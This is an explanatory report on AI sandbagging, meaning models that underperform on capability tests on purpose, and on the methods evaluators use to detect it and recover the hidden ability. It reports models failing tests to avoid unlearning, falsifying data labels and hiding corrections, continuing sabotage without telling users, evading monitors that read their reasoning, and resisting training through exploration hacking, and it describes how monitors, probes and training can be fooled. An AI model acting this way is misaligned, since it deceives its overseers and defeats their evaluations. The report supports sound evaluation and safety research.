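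The researchers then fine-tuned Kimi on invented documents that made the note credible. Its rate of deliberate failure rose to 96% on questions with the note and stayed at zero on questions without it. A believable threat is therefore enough to make a model fail almost every question once it has a motive, though Kimi's motive came from its prompt.

A model also has to work out which kind of test it is in. Many models can recognise tests, but a model that recognises one may still not know what its evaluators hope to see. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 Sol reports that the model was completely wrong about the purpose of one of Apollo Research's sandbagging tests in about 70% of samples. A model that makes this mistake could fail a test it would have been better off passing.

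Failing on purpose also takes some skill, which leading models now have for simple tests. When OpenAI told GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra to underperform on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. Writing code that fails in a natural way is harder than choosing a wrong answer, and GPT-5.6 Sol did no worse on a set of software tasks even when told to underperform.

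### Other reasons for the same low score

A model may do badly on questions about dangerous viruses because it is holding back to avoid retraining, because it is unwilling to help with something harmful, or because its developer made it weaker on that subject.

A model's aversion to harm can substantially change its test results. OpenAI gave Astra 60 multiple-choice questions on the practical know-how for making a biological weapon. Astra scored 63.33%, well under OpenAI's warning level of 80%, which is based on experts' consensus answers. Counting every refusal and deliberately incomplete answer as correct raised the score to 90%. If Astra had done as well on those questions as on the ones it answered fully, it would have scored about 86%. The raw score would have wrongly placed Astra below the warning level, even though the model had no plan to deceive anyone.

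OpenAI lists refusals and sandbagging as separate hazards in its advice to outside evaluators. The two are easy to tell apart when a model says that it won't answer. It is harder when a model objects to a question but gives a wrong answer instead of saying so, because the model is deliberately hiding its refusal, though not to protect itself from retraining.

A model can also underperform by imitating people. It learned from text full of human mistakes, so if a prompt tells it to act as a first-year student, it may make a first-year student's errors. It may also abandon a long calculation where a person would, even though it could finish. Both can happen without the model having any view about what a high score would lead to.

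Developers' own restrictions can have the largest effect. Under ordinary access, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a proof-of-concept exploit, a small program that demonstrates a security flaw. Under Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's scheme for vetted defenders, it completed 92%. OpenAI also trained Astra with a stricter refusal boundary that the company can switch on for accounts it considers high-risk. An independent tester's account could easily look high-risk after sending hundreds of dangerous requests. OpenAI disclosed both arrangements, but Anthropic's first limits on Fable 5 showed that a developer could weaken a model in secret.

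Researchers can separate these causes by keeping the questions the same and changing the consequences of a high score. If a threat to punish high scores lowers a model's score on harmless arithmetic, neither aversion to harm nor a restriction on dangerous subjects can explain the drop. Most sandbagging experiments use this design.

### From instructions to threats

In 2024, van der Weij and colleagues found that leading models could do badly on dangerous questions while keeping their general performance (recounted in Cacioli, 2026, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*). They also found that the people controlling a model could set its scores more or less as they liked. One of their methods was password-locking, which trains a model to show an ability only when the prompt contains a password. These early experiments showed that models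 could sandbag, but the researchers had chosen what the models should fail.

In December 2024, Apollo Research gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet an arithmetic test along with documents saying that a high score would trigger unlearning. The model underperformed, even when the prompt gave it no goal to protect. Apollo's explanation was that the model was trying to remain helpful, a goal it had acquired in training. This is still one of the strongest results supporting the argument that models may hide what they can do, because the researchers supplied only the threat.

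More cases followed in 2025. Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, a list of its findings on each model, records that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini sandbagged when doing so furthered their goals, and that an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 also sandbagged. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* found that GPT-5 underperformed to avoid losing capabilities it needed for a long-term goal, and that goals stated in the system prompt significantly influenced deceptive behaviour.

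Chaudhary (2026), in *Finding Ceiling of Evaluation-Awareness*, measured how much the wording of the threat matters. The models, which were fairly old by then, could open one file with the questions and another describing the evaluation. In the control condition, the description said that low scores would trigger unlearning. A short hand-written version said that scores above 50% would trigger it. Another model then rewrote this threat for up to ten rounds to make it as persuasive as possible, using the resulting scores as feedback.

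| Model | Test | Control | Hand-written threat | Optimised threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Arithmetic | 97.8% | 97.8% | 4.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science and maths questions | 81.8% | 78.8% | 68.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Arithmetic | 99.8% | 99.7% | 26.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Science and maths questions | 80.3% | 80.8% | 57.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Arithmetic | 98.2% | 93.8% | 8.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Science and maths questions | 73.5% | 72.2% | 33.3% |

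The hand-written threat had almost no effect, so an evaluator who tried only that one would have concluded that these models do not sandbag. The optimised threats warned of irreversible damage and included invented testimony from copies of the model that had supposedly lost their abilities. It is debatable whether a model that underperforms in response to such threats is protecting itself or going along with a forceful document.

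Chaudhary argues that the models really were reasoning about the threat. When he replaced the reasoning behind a deliberately wrong answer with reasoning from the control condition, the model gave the right answer in 99.3% of cases. The swap shows that the written reasoning determined the answer, but not why the model reasoned that way, since it would also work on a model that was just following instructions.

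The models were also bad at failing on purpose. GPT-4o-mini reasoned that it should fail but still submitted the right answer on 78% of the science and maths questions it had answered correctly in the control condition.

### What deliberate failure looks like

If a model knows the right answers and avoids them, it should score worse than random guessing. On a test with ten options per question, guessing gives about 10%, so a score of 2% over hundreds of questions would be strong evidence of hidden knowledge. Clinical psychologists use the same logic to catch people who fake memory loss. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026), Cacioli's pilot study, looked for this pattern in three small models told to underperform and found no score significantly below chance in 12 comparisons.

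Llama 3 8B had done something simpler, favouring the options in the middle of the list regardless of their content. Cacioli's second study confirmed this by rotating the options in 2,000 questions so that each answer appeared under a different letter. When told to underperform, the model chose E 51.2% of the time before the rotation and 49.9% after it. In the original order, its accuracy fell from 38.0% to 21.7%. With the options rotated, it was right 72.1% of the time when the correct answer was E and 4.3% of the time when it was A.

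The pattern suggests that Llama largely stopped trying to answer, rather than working out the correct answers and avoiding them. The other two models hardly complied, losing only 1.3 and 2.5 percentage points. All three are tiny by current standards, and a stronger model could choose plausible wrong answers that leave no such pattern. Cacioli suspects that this sign will be less useful for more sophisticated models.

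### Apollo's test of GPT-5.5

In April 2026 Apollo ran its sandbagging tests on a near-final version of GPT-5.5, leading the model to understand that high scores might trigger unlearning or block its deployment. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 got every question right on both variants of a question set, with and without the threat. On a third task, which gave the model an incentive to score below 50%, it scored 99.6%. GPT-5.5 was the first OpenAI model Apollo had tested that did not sandbag on any of these tasks.

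GPT-5.5 often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, which complicates the results. On the third task, its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognised an alignment test in 52% of the samples with the threat and none of the samples without it. In some, the model correctly identified the exercise as a test of sandbagging or deception.

The result shows that GPT-5.5 can do these tasks, since knowing about the test could not have supplied right answers it was unable to produce. It is uncertain why the model gave those answers. A model trying to look trustworthy would answer correctly in a test it recognised as a test of sandbagging, but it might still deliberately fail a real test of dangerous abilities.

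Awareness that GPT-5.5 expressed in writing cannot account for its high score on the third task, where only 0.4% of answers were wrong. Even if every mistake fell in the 48% of samples without clear signs of awareness, the model was still right in at least 99.2% of those, assuming each sample counts equally. Apollo's test does not rule out that the model was aware without writing it down, which could explain the score.

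The complete absence of test awareness in the controls also points to a problem with the design, because it shows that the threat of unlearning gave the test away. To see whether a model would answer wrongly on purpose to avoid unlearning, an evaluator has to make it aware of the unlearning, but a document that conveniently describes the threat can make the model suspect a test. One way around this is to fine-tune the model to believe the threat, as Haroen and colleagues did with Kimi.

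OpenAI says the result suggests "little behavioral evidence of strategic underperformance" and warns against reading too much into it. That seems right, if the claim is limited to these tasks and this threat. Apollo repeated the test with GPT-5.6 Sol in July, and that model's accuracy also did not fall when it had an incentive to answer wrongly.

### Has it happened without a supplied motive?

The closest case on a real capability test involved the helpful-only version of Mythos 5. It considered refusing or underperforming on a few biology tasks, although nobody had threatened it or told it to fail. But aversion to harm would explain this at least as well as a plan to avoid restrictions. Anthropic's later check of Mythos 5.1 transcripts found no clear sign of sandbagging.

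These checks do not distinguish motives very well. *Sandbagging*, an online summary of Anthropic's methods, describes an earlier review of 1,000 transcripts from Claude Mythos Preview. The 597 biology transcripts came from a helpful-only version, because refusals are more common in that subject. The grading model looked for refusals, deliberate inaccuracy and low helpfulness, which a model uncomfortable with the subject might show as readily as one deliberately hiding its abilities.

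Apollo tested GPT-6 Astra on a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. In some follow-up conversations, Astra repeated the false claims to a human or withheld corrections. When told in the prompt that inaccurate data would harm the models' welfare, Astra falsified labels in none of 20,000 runs, compared with about 34 expected at its earlier rate.

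Astra falsified labels and presented the bad work as good, which is close to sandbagging. But the task was not a capability test, and a low score would not have protected Astra from anything. The effect of the explanation could mean that Astra cares about the welfare of AI systems, or that it is careless and takes more care when told the work matters. Apollo had only three days for testing and did not treat the low rates as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

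AISI tested whether models would deliberately do poor work on AI safety research, where a model might have its own reasons to slow progress. It found no confirmed case in GPT-5.6 Sol or Astra when the transcript contained no earlier sabotage. When AISI supplied a transcript that already contained sabotage, GPT-5.6 Sol continued it about 1% of the time. In 76% of those cases, the model discussed the sabotage in its reasoning but did not mention it in its messages to the user. The motive for continuing came from the transcript AISI had supplied.

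### Obedience or concealment?

A sceptic can explain most of these results without assuming that the models have goals of their own. Language models tend to do what their prompts suggest, so a document that dwells on the dangers of a high score can lead them to produce a low one. A model may also answer wrongly because the context implies that the grader wants wrong answers. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Shanghai AI Laboratory, summarises experiments in which models were told to hit particular levels of accuracy. The models that were better at reasoning and following instructions underperformed more readily, as one would expect if they were obeying the prompt.

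The trend in OpenAI's models also supports the sceptic's view. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are more capable than o3 and GPT-5, and so should be better at recognising what a threat implies, yet their scores did not fall in Apollo's tests. The Claude 3.5 Sonnet result is harder to dismiss, because the prompt contained no goal. But it concerns one old model that had just read a document describing the consequences of a high score.

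The usual reply is that successful sandbagging would be hard to detect, so the lack of known cases is weaker evidence than it seems. OpenAI's tests of Astra give this some support. When OpenAI told the model to underperform on WMDP and hide the fact, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. On software tasks, the monitor caught none of Astra's sandbagging.

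Even over a long test, honest mistakes make it hard to detect sandbagging with a monitor that catches one deliberate wrong answer in nine. Astra's score fell by about 16 points on 400 questions, or roughly 64 answers, and such a monitor would flag at most seven of them. If it also wrongly flagged 2% of the other answers, it would raise about seven false alarms, making the real cases hard to pick out. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch an attempt by the model to sandbag covertly.

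These results show what Astra can do when told to. When OpenAI told it to underperform and mentioned that a monitor would read its reasoning, but did not ask it to evade the monitor, Astra did not try to hide what it was doing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) notes that the evidence on evasion comes largely from tests that instructed the model to evade. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra can hide reasoning it needs for a hard task inside unrelated text. Covert failure is therefore easiest on quiz questions, where a model can choose a wrong answer without writing anything about it.

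METR (2026) writes that it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer bad tendencies, because they might have learned to evade detection. It has some grounds for this, since the incidents OpenAI reported to it included attempts by a model to get another copy to conceal evidence of misalignment. But if suspicious and clean transcripts both count as signs of sandbagging, no transcript could be evidence against sandbagging. METR's argument shows that clean transcripts are weak evidence of honesty, which is a good reason to look for hidden ability in other ways, but it is not evidence that any model is sandbagging.

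Ordinary use provides another check. A model that hides an ability in tests also has to hide it from users, or developers will notice the discrepancy. Programming skill would be very hard to keep hidden, because millions of people ask for it every day. It would be much easier to hide an ability to design pathogens, since few people have a legitimate reason to ask for that and safeguards block most requests.

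## Which methods recover hidden ability, and what access does each need?

Fine-tuning a model on correct answers has recovered hidden ability more reliably than any other method, sometimes from a single example. It requires permission to train the model, which outside evaluators often lack. Prompting needs only ordinary access, but it fails against models carefully trained to hide their abilities. Methods that read or alter a model's internal workings have had mixed results. Nearly all of this evidence comes from models built to underperform, because researchers have no confirmed case of a model doing so naturally.

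### Models with a password

To check whether a method recovers hidden ability, researchers need a model whose hidden ability they already know. They make one by password-locking a capable model, so that it imitates a much weaker model whenever the password is missing. They then try to get the good answers back without the password. The score with the password shows how much there was to recover, so the share recovered is

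R = (score after the method − locked score) / (score with the password − locked score).

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues introduced password-locking in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). They count a model as having a capability if some reasonable prompt would bring it out, and call the capability hidden from anyone who does not know such a prompt. Hofstätter and colleagues made a harder version for *The Elicitation Game* (2025) by adding circuit breaking, further training that pushes the model's internal activations away from their usual values whenever the password is missing.

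A password-locked model is trained to follow a simple rule. A model that sandbagged by its own reasoning would have to work out when to fail, on which tasks and how convincingly. That reasoning might appear in its chain of thought, so locked models are probably too hard a test for methods that read the chain of thought. Such a model might also adapt, for example by cooperating during fine-tuning and holding back again afterwards, which probably makes locked models too easy a test for fine-tuning.

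The lock may also be easier to remove than one that arises naturally. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this with tiny models on a toy task. Models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked later, but fine-tuning still unlocked them.

### The auditing game

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest between two AISI teams that compared ten methods. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, and a blue team of the same size had to identify which ones were sandbagging and on which tests. The tests covered reasoning puzzles, coding, hacking puzzles, graduate-level science and tic-tac-toe.

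A referee enforced the rules. Every sandbagger had to score at least 10 points higher with its password on at least one test. The red team's training could not lower an honest model's score by more than five points on any test. The red team could give any model odd but harmless habits to cause false alarms.

The blue team did not know how the red team had trained the models. For comparison, it had Llama 3.1 8B, a weak model that it knew to be honest. In phase one, it had 160 person-hours and could use prompts, transcripts and activations. In phase two, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models, using up to 16 correct demonstrations. To win, it had to assign a sandbagging probability of at least 90% to each sandbagger and at most 50% to each honest model.

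| Model | What the red team made | Blue team's probability of sandbagging, phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger that imitates Llama 3.1 8B on most tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger on the hacking puzzles only; overuses double negatives | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest; overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest; sometimes switches language while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
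| Yew | Honest; a copy of Llama 3.1 8B with extra layers that do nothing | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in phase one and two in phase two, while coin flips would have got two or three right. After phase one, it was confident that Cedar was the only model fit to deploy. Its confidence percentages were probably exaggerated because the rules rewarded confidence, but its ranking of the models was also wrong.

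### Prompting

Evaluators can try worked examples, encouragement, role-play or a different system prompt through the ordinary product. In *The Elicitation Game*, prompting recovered hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, even from the circuit-broken models. On coding tasks, only further training recovered those models' ability.

The blue team based most of its phase-one judgements on prompting. Besides worked examples, it tried 16 system prompts, including Bible verses and instructions to do badly. It reasoned that an irrelevant prompt should not help an honest model, so a jump in the score would be suspicious. But irrelevant prompts did help honest models, and different models responded to different prompts, so Llama 3.1 8B was a poor guide to what was normal. Cedar improved less than the honest Yew. Prompting had one real success, raising Oak's score on the hacking puzzles by 8 points,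 but the blue team could not tell it apart from the false alarms.

The blue team also tried to elicit incriminating statements from the models by chatting with them, jailbreaking them and having them predict their own prompts. The sandbagging models made such statements no more often than the honest ones.

### Reading what the model writes

Reading transcripts can expose a sandbagger that makes implausible mistakes. In an easier trial game, the blue team caught one of two sandbaggers this way. The red team had trained that model on the answers of a model told to underperform, and some of its errors were obviously intentional. Cedar had instead learned from a weaker model's real answers, so it made the same kinds of mistakes as an honest weak model, and the blue team could not detect the sandbagging from its transcripts.

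Honest models, by contrast, aroused suspicion. An AI tool that compared transcripts treated Baobab's score of 49.9% on the science questions as a sign that it had aimed for half. The blue team suspected Yew because it repeated commands that had already failed, but Yew was the trusted model in disguise. The team had expected every model to be better than Llama 3.1 8B, so it mistook ordinary weakness for concealment.

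Access to the raw chain of thought helps evaluators detect deliberate underperformance when a model reasons about it. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open model, to underperform on coding and biology tasks whenever they saw signs of a safety test. These models discussed their plans in their chain of thought, and monitors that read it reliably identified them. A monitor that saw only the final code and a short justification also reliably distinguished them from smaller models that were weaker but not underperforming on purpose.

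Jang and colleagues expect stealthier models to be harder to catch, and Cedar shows that such models are possible. OpenAI's monitor also missed most of GPT-6 Astra's deliberately wrong answers when OpenAI told the model to hide them. Even when monitoring works, it does not recover the hidden ability, because the evaluator learns that the score is too low but not what it should have been.

### Adding noise to the weights

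Tice and colleagues (2025), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, proposed a cruder test. Evaluators add a small random number to each of the model's weights,

θ′ = θ + ε,

where ε comes from a normal distribution with spread σ, and repeat the test as σ grows. An honest model usually gets worse. A sandbagging model may get better for a while, because the noise can disrupt whatever makes it fail before it destroys the ability itself. The result is the improvement ratio, the best score at any noise level divided by the score without noise.

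The method needs no correct demonstrations, and Tice and colleagues found that it distinguished sandbagging models from ordinary ones. As expected, when the trigger was present, the accuracy of Jang and colleagues' coding model rose at moderate noise and then collapsed, while without the trigger it fell steadily.

Taylor and colleagues got weaker results when they tried noise after the game. The score roughly doubled for models that had only been told to sandbag. For Cedar and Oak, the average ratio was 1.09 on tasks where they sandbagged and 1.04 on tasks where they did not. That difference is too small and inconsistent to identify a sandbagger. Chance also raises the ratio, because the ratio uses the best of many noisy scores. Evaluators can reduce this effect with more runs, but those are expensive on long agent tasks.

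### Steering the activations

Evaluators with access to a model's activations can try to reverse the decision to fail while the model is running. Ordinary steering adds a fixed push in one direction, and it largely failed on the circuit-broken models in *The Elicitation Game*. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, set the signal to a chosen value instead:

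h → h + (t − h · v)v.

Here h is the model's activations at one layer, v is the unit vector in the direction that separates honest from sandbagging runs, and t is the average position of honest runs along v. The edit sets the position of h along v to t and leaves the rest of h unchanged.

The timing of the edit matters because a language model processes text in successive layers. According to the paper, early layers represent the intention to sandbag along the direction v, and a later layer uses it to determine the answer. If the edit comes too early, later layers restore the intention, and if it comes too late, the answer is already determined.

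Tan and colleagues tested layer editing on three small models that sandbagged because of a prompt, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Editing a single layer recovered most of the ability in 28 of 33 runs, with a median recovery of 96%. Editing many layers at once did worse than editing the best single layer in 11 of the runs. On circuit-broken models the edit failed at every layer, since circuit breaking changes much more than one direction.

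A different method, inserting stored activations from a prompt that contained the password, fully recovered those models' hidden ability, but it is mathematically equivalent to typing the password in. A wrong password in the same format worked equally well, which would help an evaluator who knew the format but not the exact string.

An evaluator would struggle to use either technique on an unknown model. To find v, Tan and colleagues compared honest and sandbagging runs on the same 40 questions, but an evaluator who could already make the model answer honestly would have little need to steer it. Tan and colleagues list building the edit without honest runs as future work, and point out that anyone with this much access could fine-tune the model instead.

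### Probes

A linear probe reads a model's activations without changing them. The blue team had each model pretend to be an honest or a dishonest character making statements about the world, and trained a probe to tell the two apart. It then ran the probe on the tests, hoping it would classify deliberate failure as dishonesty.

The probe's scores for Cedar were clearly higher than for the trusted model across many tests, and later checks showed that they fell when Cedar received its password. This was the best evidence available in phase one, but the blue team did not trust it enough to act on it.

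The blue team had reasons to doubt the probe results. Double negatives triggered the probes on Baobab and Oak, as the red team had hoped. Oak's final-layer probe did not respond even when the blue team told the model to sandbag. Maple looked deceptive only because the team had compared it with a small set of ordinary conversations, and the effect disappeared with a larger set. On tic-tac-toe, Cedar's probe tended to signal more deception when the model played well than when it blundered on purpose.

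A probe also needs a baseline of behaviour known to be honest. If an untrusted model holds back during the baseline too, its test results will look normal by comparison. Evaluators can choose a baseline where the model has no reason to hold back, such as casual chat, but such a baseline differs more from the test, and the probe may respond to that difference rather than to the model holding back.

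Probes trained on examples of sandbagging did about as well as those trained on dishonesty. Taylor and colleagues also tried sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many features that can be labelled in words. In Cedar and Oak, some of the strongest features concerned hedging and programming errors. But in the ordinary Llama model that both were built from, the strongest feature concerned refusing unethical requests, although the model had refused nothing. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites more recent evidence that probes vary from model to model and carry over poorly from one type of deception to another.

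### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes the model until it gives better answers. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate correct demonstrations. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, and training makes it more likely to produce answers like those that scored highly.

Greenblatt and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as writing code. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, probably because a one-letter answer contains little information and is easy to memorise. Unlocking one subject often unlocked others, even when each had its own password.

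The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. Locked models given demonstrations from a weak model outperformed that model but often stayed well below their hidden ability, however many demonstrations were used. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

Reinforcement learning needs a reliable way to score answers, but it doesn't need demonstrations. It recovered most of the hidden ability in writing and criticising code. It did much worse in mathematics, where the locked models imitated a model so weak that they hardly ever produced a correct solution to reinforce.

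In phase two of the auditing game, the blue team trained every model except Yew repeatedly on a single transcript of a stronger Claude model solving a test question. Cedar then scored higher than it had with its password on every test the team tried, and the team correctly changed its mind about Cedar. The team ran out of time before training any model on the hacking puzzles, the only test on which Oak sandbagged. When researchers later trained Oak on one demonstration of solving these puzzles, its score rose by about 35 points.

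Training on a demonstration worked only if it came from a test on which the model was sandbagging. Cedar sandbagged on the science, hacking and tic-tac-toe tests, and training it on a science question raised its score by 17 points on the hacking puzzles and 41 points on tic-tac-toe. By contrast, Oak hardly improved on the hacking puzzles after training on other tests.

The blue team also trained models to stop refusing harmful requests. This training had recovered hidden ability in *The Elicitation Game*, but here it helped none of the models and lowered most scores. Taylor and colleagues suggest that earlier studies succeeded because their training questions were much more similar to the tests.

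| Method | Access needed | Result on models built to underperform |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Ordinary inputs and outputs | Recovered multiple-choice answers in *The Elicitation Game*; failed on Cedar and on code from circuit-broken models |
| Reading outputs and reasoning | Transcripts, ideally with the raw chain of thought | Caught models that reasoned about failing; missed Cedar; recovers no ability |
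| Noise | Permission to alter the weights | Large gains for models told to fail; small, unreliable gains for Cedar and Oak |
| Steering | Reading and altering activations | Median recovery of 96% on simpler locks; failed on circuit-broken models |
| Probes | Reading activations | Flagged Cedar; missed Oak; gave false alarms on honest models |
| Fine-tuning | Permission to train the model, plus good demonstrations or reliable scoring | Full recovery from one demonstration of the same test; also improved honest models |

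### When honest models improve too

The single demonstration also helped models that were hiding nothing. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, so the blue team kept suspecting it. Llama 3.1 8B gained 10 points on some of the reasoning puzzles. Nearly every model became almost unbeatable at tic-tac-toe, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could win by copying the moves it had seen.

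Training can also raise honest models' scores, which makes it an unreliable way to detect sandbagging when sandbagging is rare. Suppose 5 models in 100 sandbag, and evaluators flag any model that gains at least 10 points from training. If all 5 sandbagging models gain that much, but so do one in five of the honest models, evaluators would flag 5 sandbagging models and 19 honest ones. Only 21% of the flagged models would be sandbagging.

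The size of the gain also doesn't show whether training recovered hidden ability or taught the model something new. Oak's password raised its score on the hacking puzzles by only 13 points, while training raised it by 35, almost three times the amount of sandbagging. The other 22 points came from either ability that the password had not brought out or something the model learned from the demonstration.

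An evaluator who only wants to know what a model can do may not need to separate these causes. The higher score is the better estimate of capability whether the first was low because of deceit or a clumsy prompt, provided the model has not memorised the answer, as in tic-tac-toe. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train on the test task to remove possible sandbagging, even if they can't tell whether there was any. Detection still matters for other decisions because, as the AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* notes, a model that sandbags may be deceptive in other ways.

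### Why fine-tuning should work

Redwood Research gives a theoretical reason to expect these results. A sandbagging model follows reasoning such as "this is a test, so I should do badly". If that reasoning lowers the model's score on the measure used in training, training can raise the score by removing the reasoning. This should take few examples, because "do not sandbag" is a simple rule, much like "do not refuse".

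The argument requires the model to hold back during training as well as in the test, since training cannot correct behaviour that does not occur. It also requires the training signal to score a deliberately poor answer lower than the model's best one.

Fine-tuning can also recover ability for a reason that would not carry over to a real sandbagger. In the experiments described in *An empirical study of methods for SFTing opaque reasoning*, system prompts told some models to sandbag. Fine-tuning restored their performance by making them worse at following system prompts, not by making them averse to sandbagging. A model with its own reason to fail would not depend on such a prompt.

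### A model that holds back only in the test

With few training tasks, the first condition can fail by chance. Redwood imagines a developer with ten dangerous tasks who uses five for training and five for testing. If the model sandbags only on the task that measures collusion with other models, there is a 50% chance that this task is in the test half and the model is never trained on it. The blue team's training failed on Oak in much the same way.

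A model might also recognise when it is being trained on human demonstrations, because they read differently from its own writing. It could then imitate them faithfully and still sandbag whenever the text was its own. Redwood suggests inserting human passages into the model's answers at irregular points, so that the model cannot predict whose words come next.

In *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision*, Ryd, Bartsch and colleagues (2026) measured how much less ability is recovered when a model can tell training from deployment. A red team trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to give plausible wrong answers in mathematics, science and programming. A blue team then tried to recover the model's ability using only weaker models as teachers and judges. When the model could not tell training from deployment, the best method recovered 88% of its ability in mathematics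 and 99% in science, even with a very weak teacher. Recovery dropped to 36% and 60% when it could, according to The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally*. In some runs, the model learned to answer correctly during training but kept sandbagging afterwards.

That result limits what evaluators can conclude from the password experiments. A password-locked model that has no information about training will not cooperate strategically, but many current models can recognise tests and may be able to recognise training too.

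### Tasks that people cannot judge or demonstrate

The second condition fails when the people or models supplying the training signal cannot recognise good work. If a model can do something better than any available expert, training it on expert demonstrations will teach it to do worse than its best. Reinforcement learning may teach it to fool graders who can't tell its best work from a convincing imitation.

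This can happen before a model is better than people overall. Redwood notes that on one set of AI research tasks, models checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did. Training a model to copy the experts could remove a strategy that suits it better. People can partly make up for this by spending a week judging or improving work that took the model five minutes.

Ryd and colleagues tested how well weak supervision recovers a sandbagging model's hidden ability. The Decoder reports that supervised fine-tuning on answers from GPT-4o-mini recovered 85% to 94% of the model's performance. With the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B as the teacher, recovery in mathematics fell to 40%. Reinforcement learning alone nearly always failed, because the model learned to write wrong answers that persuaded its judge.

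Combining imitation with reinforcement learning worked much better. After imitating even poor demonstrations, the model stopped sandbagging and began trying to answer correctly, and reinforcement learning could then strengthen its better attempts. The combination recovered between 88% and 99% of the hidden ability, even with the very weak supervisor. Supervised fine-tuning on just ten verified correct answers also recovered between 83% and 99%, which suggests that evaluators should put scarce expert time into a few excellent demonstrations. All of these tasks were short and had a correct answer, advantages that a research project lacks.

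### A model that avoids good strategies

Reinforcement learning has a further weakness, since it can only strengthen what the model tries. Researchers call it exploration hacking when a model deliberately avoids good strategies during training so that they never earn a reward. In the kind of reinforcement learning that Jang and colleagues used, the model answers the same question several times, and each answer counts according to how it compares with the others:

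advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / spread of rewards in the group.

If every answer in a group earns the same reward, the advantages are all zero and the model learns nothing from that group. Suppose a model that is withholding correct answers still gives one in every 1,000 attempts. A group of 16 answers then has only about a 1.6% chance of containing a correct one, so nearly every group provides no training signal.

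Jang and colleagues compared two ways of deliberately failing a multiple-choice biology test. One model tried to pick any wrong answer, and reinforcement learning raised its accuracy from 25%, which is chance, to over 50%. Another always picked the shortest option, and its accuracy did not change. It nearly always gave the same answer to a given question, right or wrong, so training had few differences between answers to learn from. In a version with a search tool, reinforcement learning lowered the sandbagging model's accuracy on questions marked as part of an evaluation and raised it on the rest.

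Supervised fine-tuning avoids this problem because the model does not have to find the good answer itself. On the biology test with the search tool, accuracy rose from 80% to 98% after ten training steps. On coding, about 100 steps of training on good solutions from a smaller model fully restored the performance of even the version that had resisted reinforcement learning. Where nobody can supply complete solutions, Redwood suggests that people propose strategies for the model to try and check that it follows them. Finer scoring also helps because it rewards partial progress, so a program that passes three tests out of ten scores higher than one that passes two.

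Leading models have not yet been shown to engage in exploration hacking habitually. Jang and colleagues put 12 of them in an environment with files describing the training process and why a high score might matter. Many models reasoned about the situation without acting on it, but about 18% of responses counted as exploration hacking even when the models had the least information. The researchers designed the scenario to give the models a motive, and the models were answering questions rather than being trained, so the experiment does not show that they could have resisted training.

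Redwood raises two more speculative failures. A model might learn during a long task, such as a month of work, in a way that training on shorter tasks neither produced nor can draw out. A very advanced model might also make its performance collapse if training began to change its goals, so that training steered away from changing them. Redwood is unsure whether this strategy would work.

### What this means for helpful-only models

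Developers often test dangerous abilities by prompting a helpful-only model instead of fine-tuning it on each dangerous task. By the same argument, this is enough when the cause of underperformance also affects the tasks used in helpful-only training, because the training then removes it. Aversion to harm probably meets this condition, since a model reluctant to help with one dangerous request is likely to be reluctant with others. If the training includes some dangerous tasks, it should remove most of this reluctance, though Mythos 5's helpful-only version still showed a little in biology.

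A model might sandbag selectively, cooperating throughout helpful-only training and holding back only on the few evaluations that matter most to it. To rely on prompting alone, a developer would have to show that this is unlikely. Otherwise, the developer needs to fine-tune the model on the specific ability being evaluated.

If a model sandbags on only a few tasks, its low scores may look odd beside its other skills or break a trend across earlier models. If it sandbags on many, ordinary training is likely to correct it, because developers work hard to improve skills they can sell. This trade-off is much weaker for abilities that nobody knows how to predict, because a low score would not be surprising. Redwood's example is a model's ability to manipulate its own activations to fool a probe.

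When Redwood made this argument, it assumed that models were not yet capable of targeted sandbagging, so prompting a helpful-only version would be enough. GPT-6 Astra has since succeeded at hiding deliberate errors when told to, which makes that assumption harder to defend, at least for multiple-choice tests. A developer can still argue that a model has no inclination to sandbag, but this is hard to verify if the model recognises tests. Fine-tuning on the dangerous task avoids relying on that claim, as long as the model does not treat the training differently from other situations.

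## What does each level of access add, and is full access always needed?

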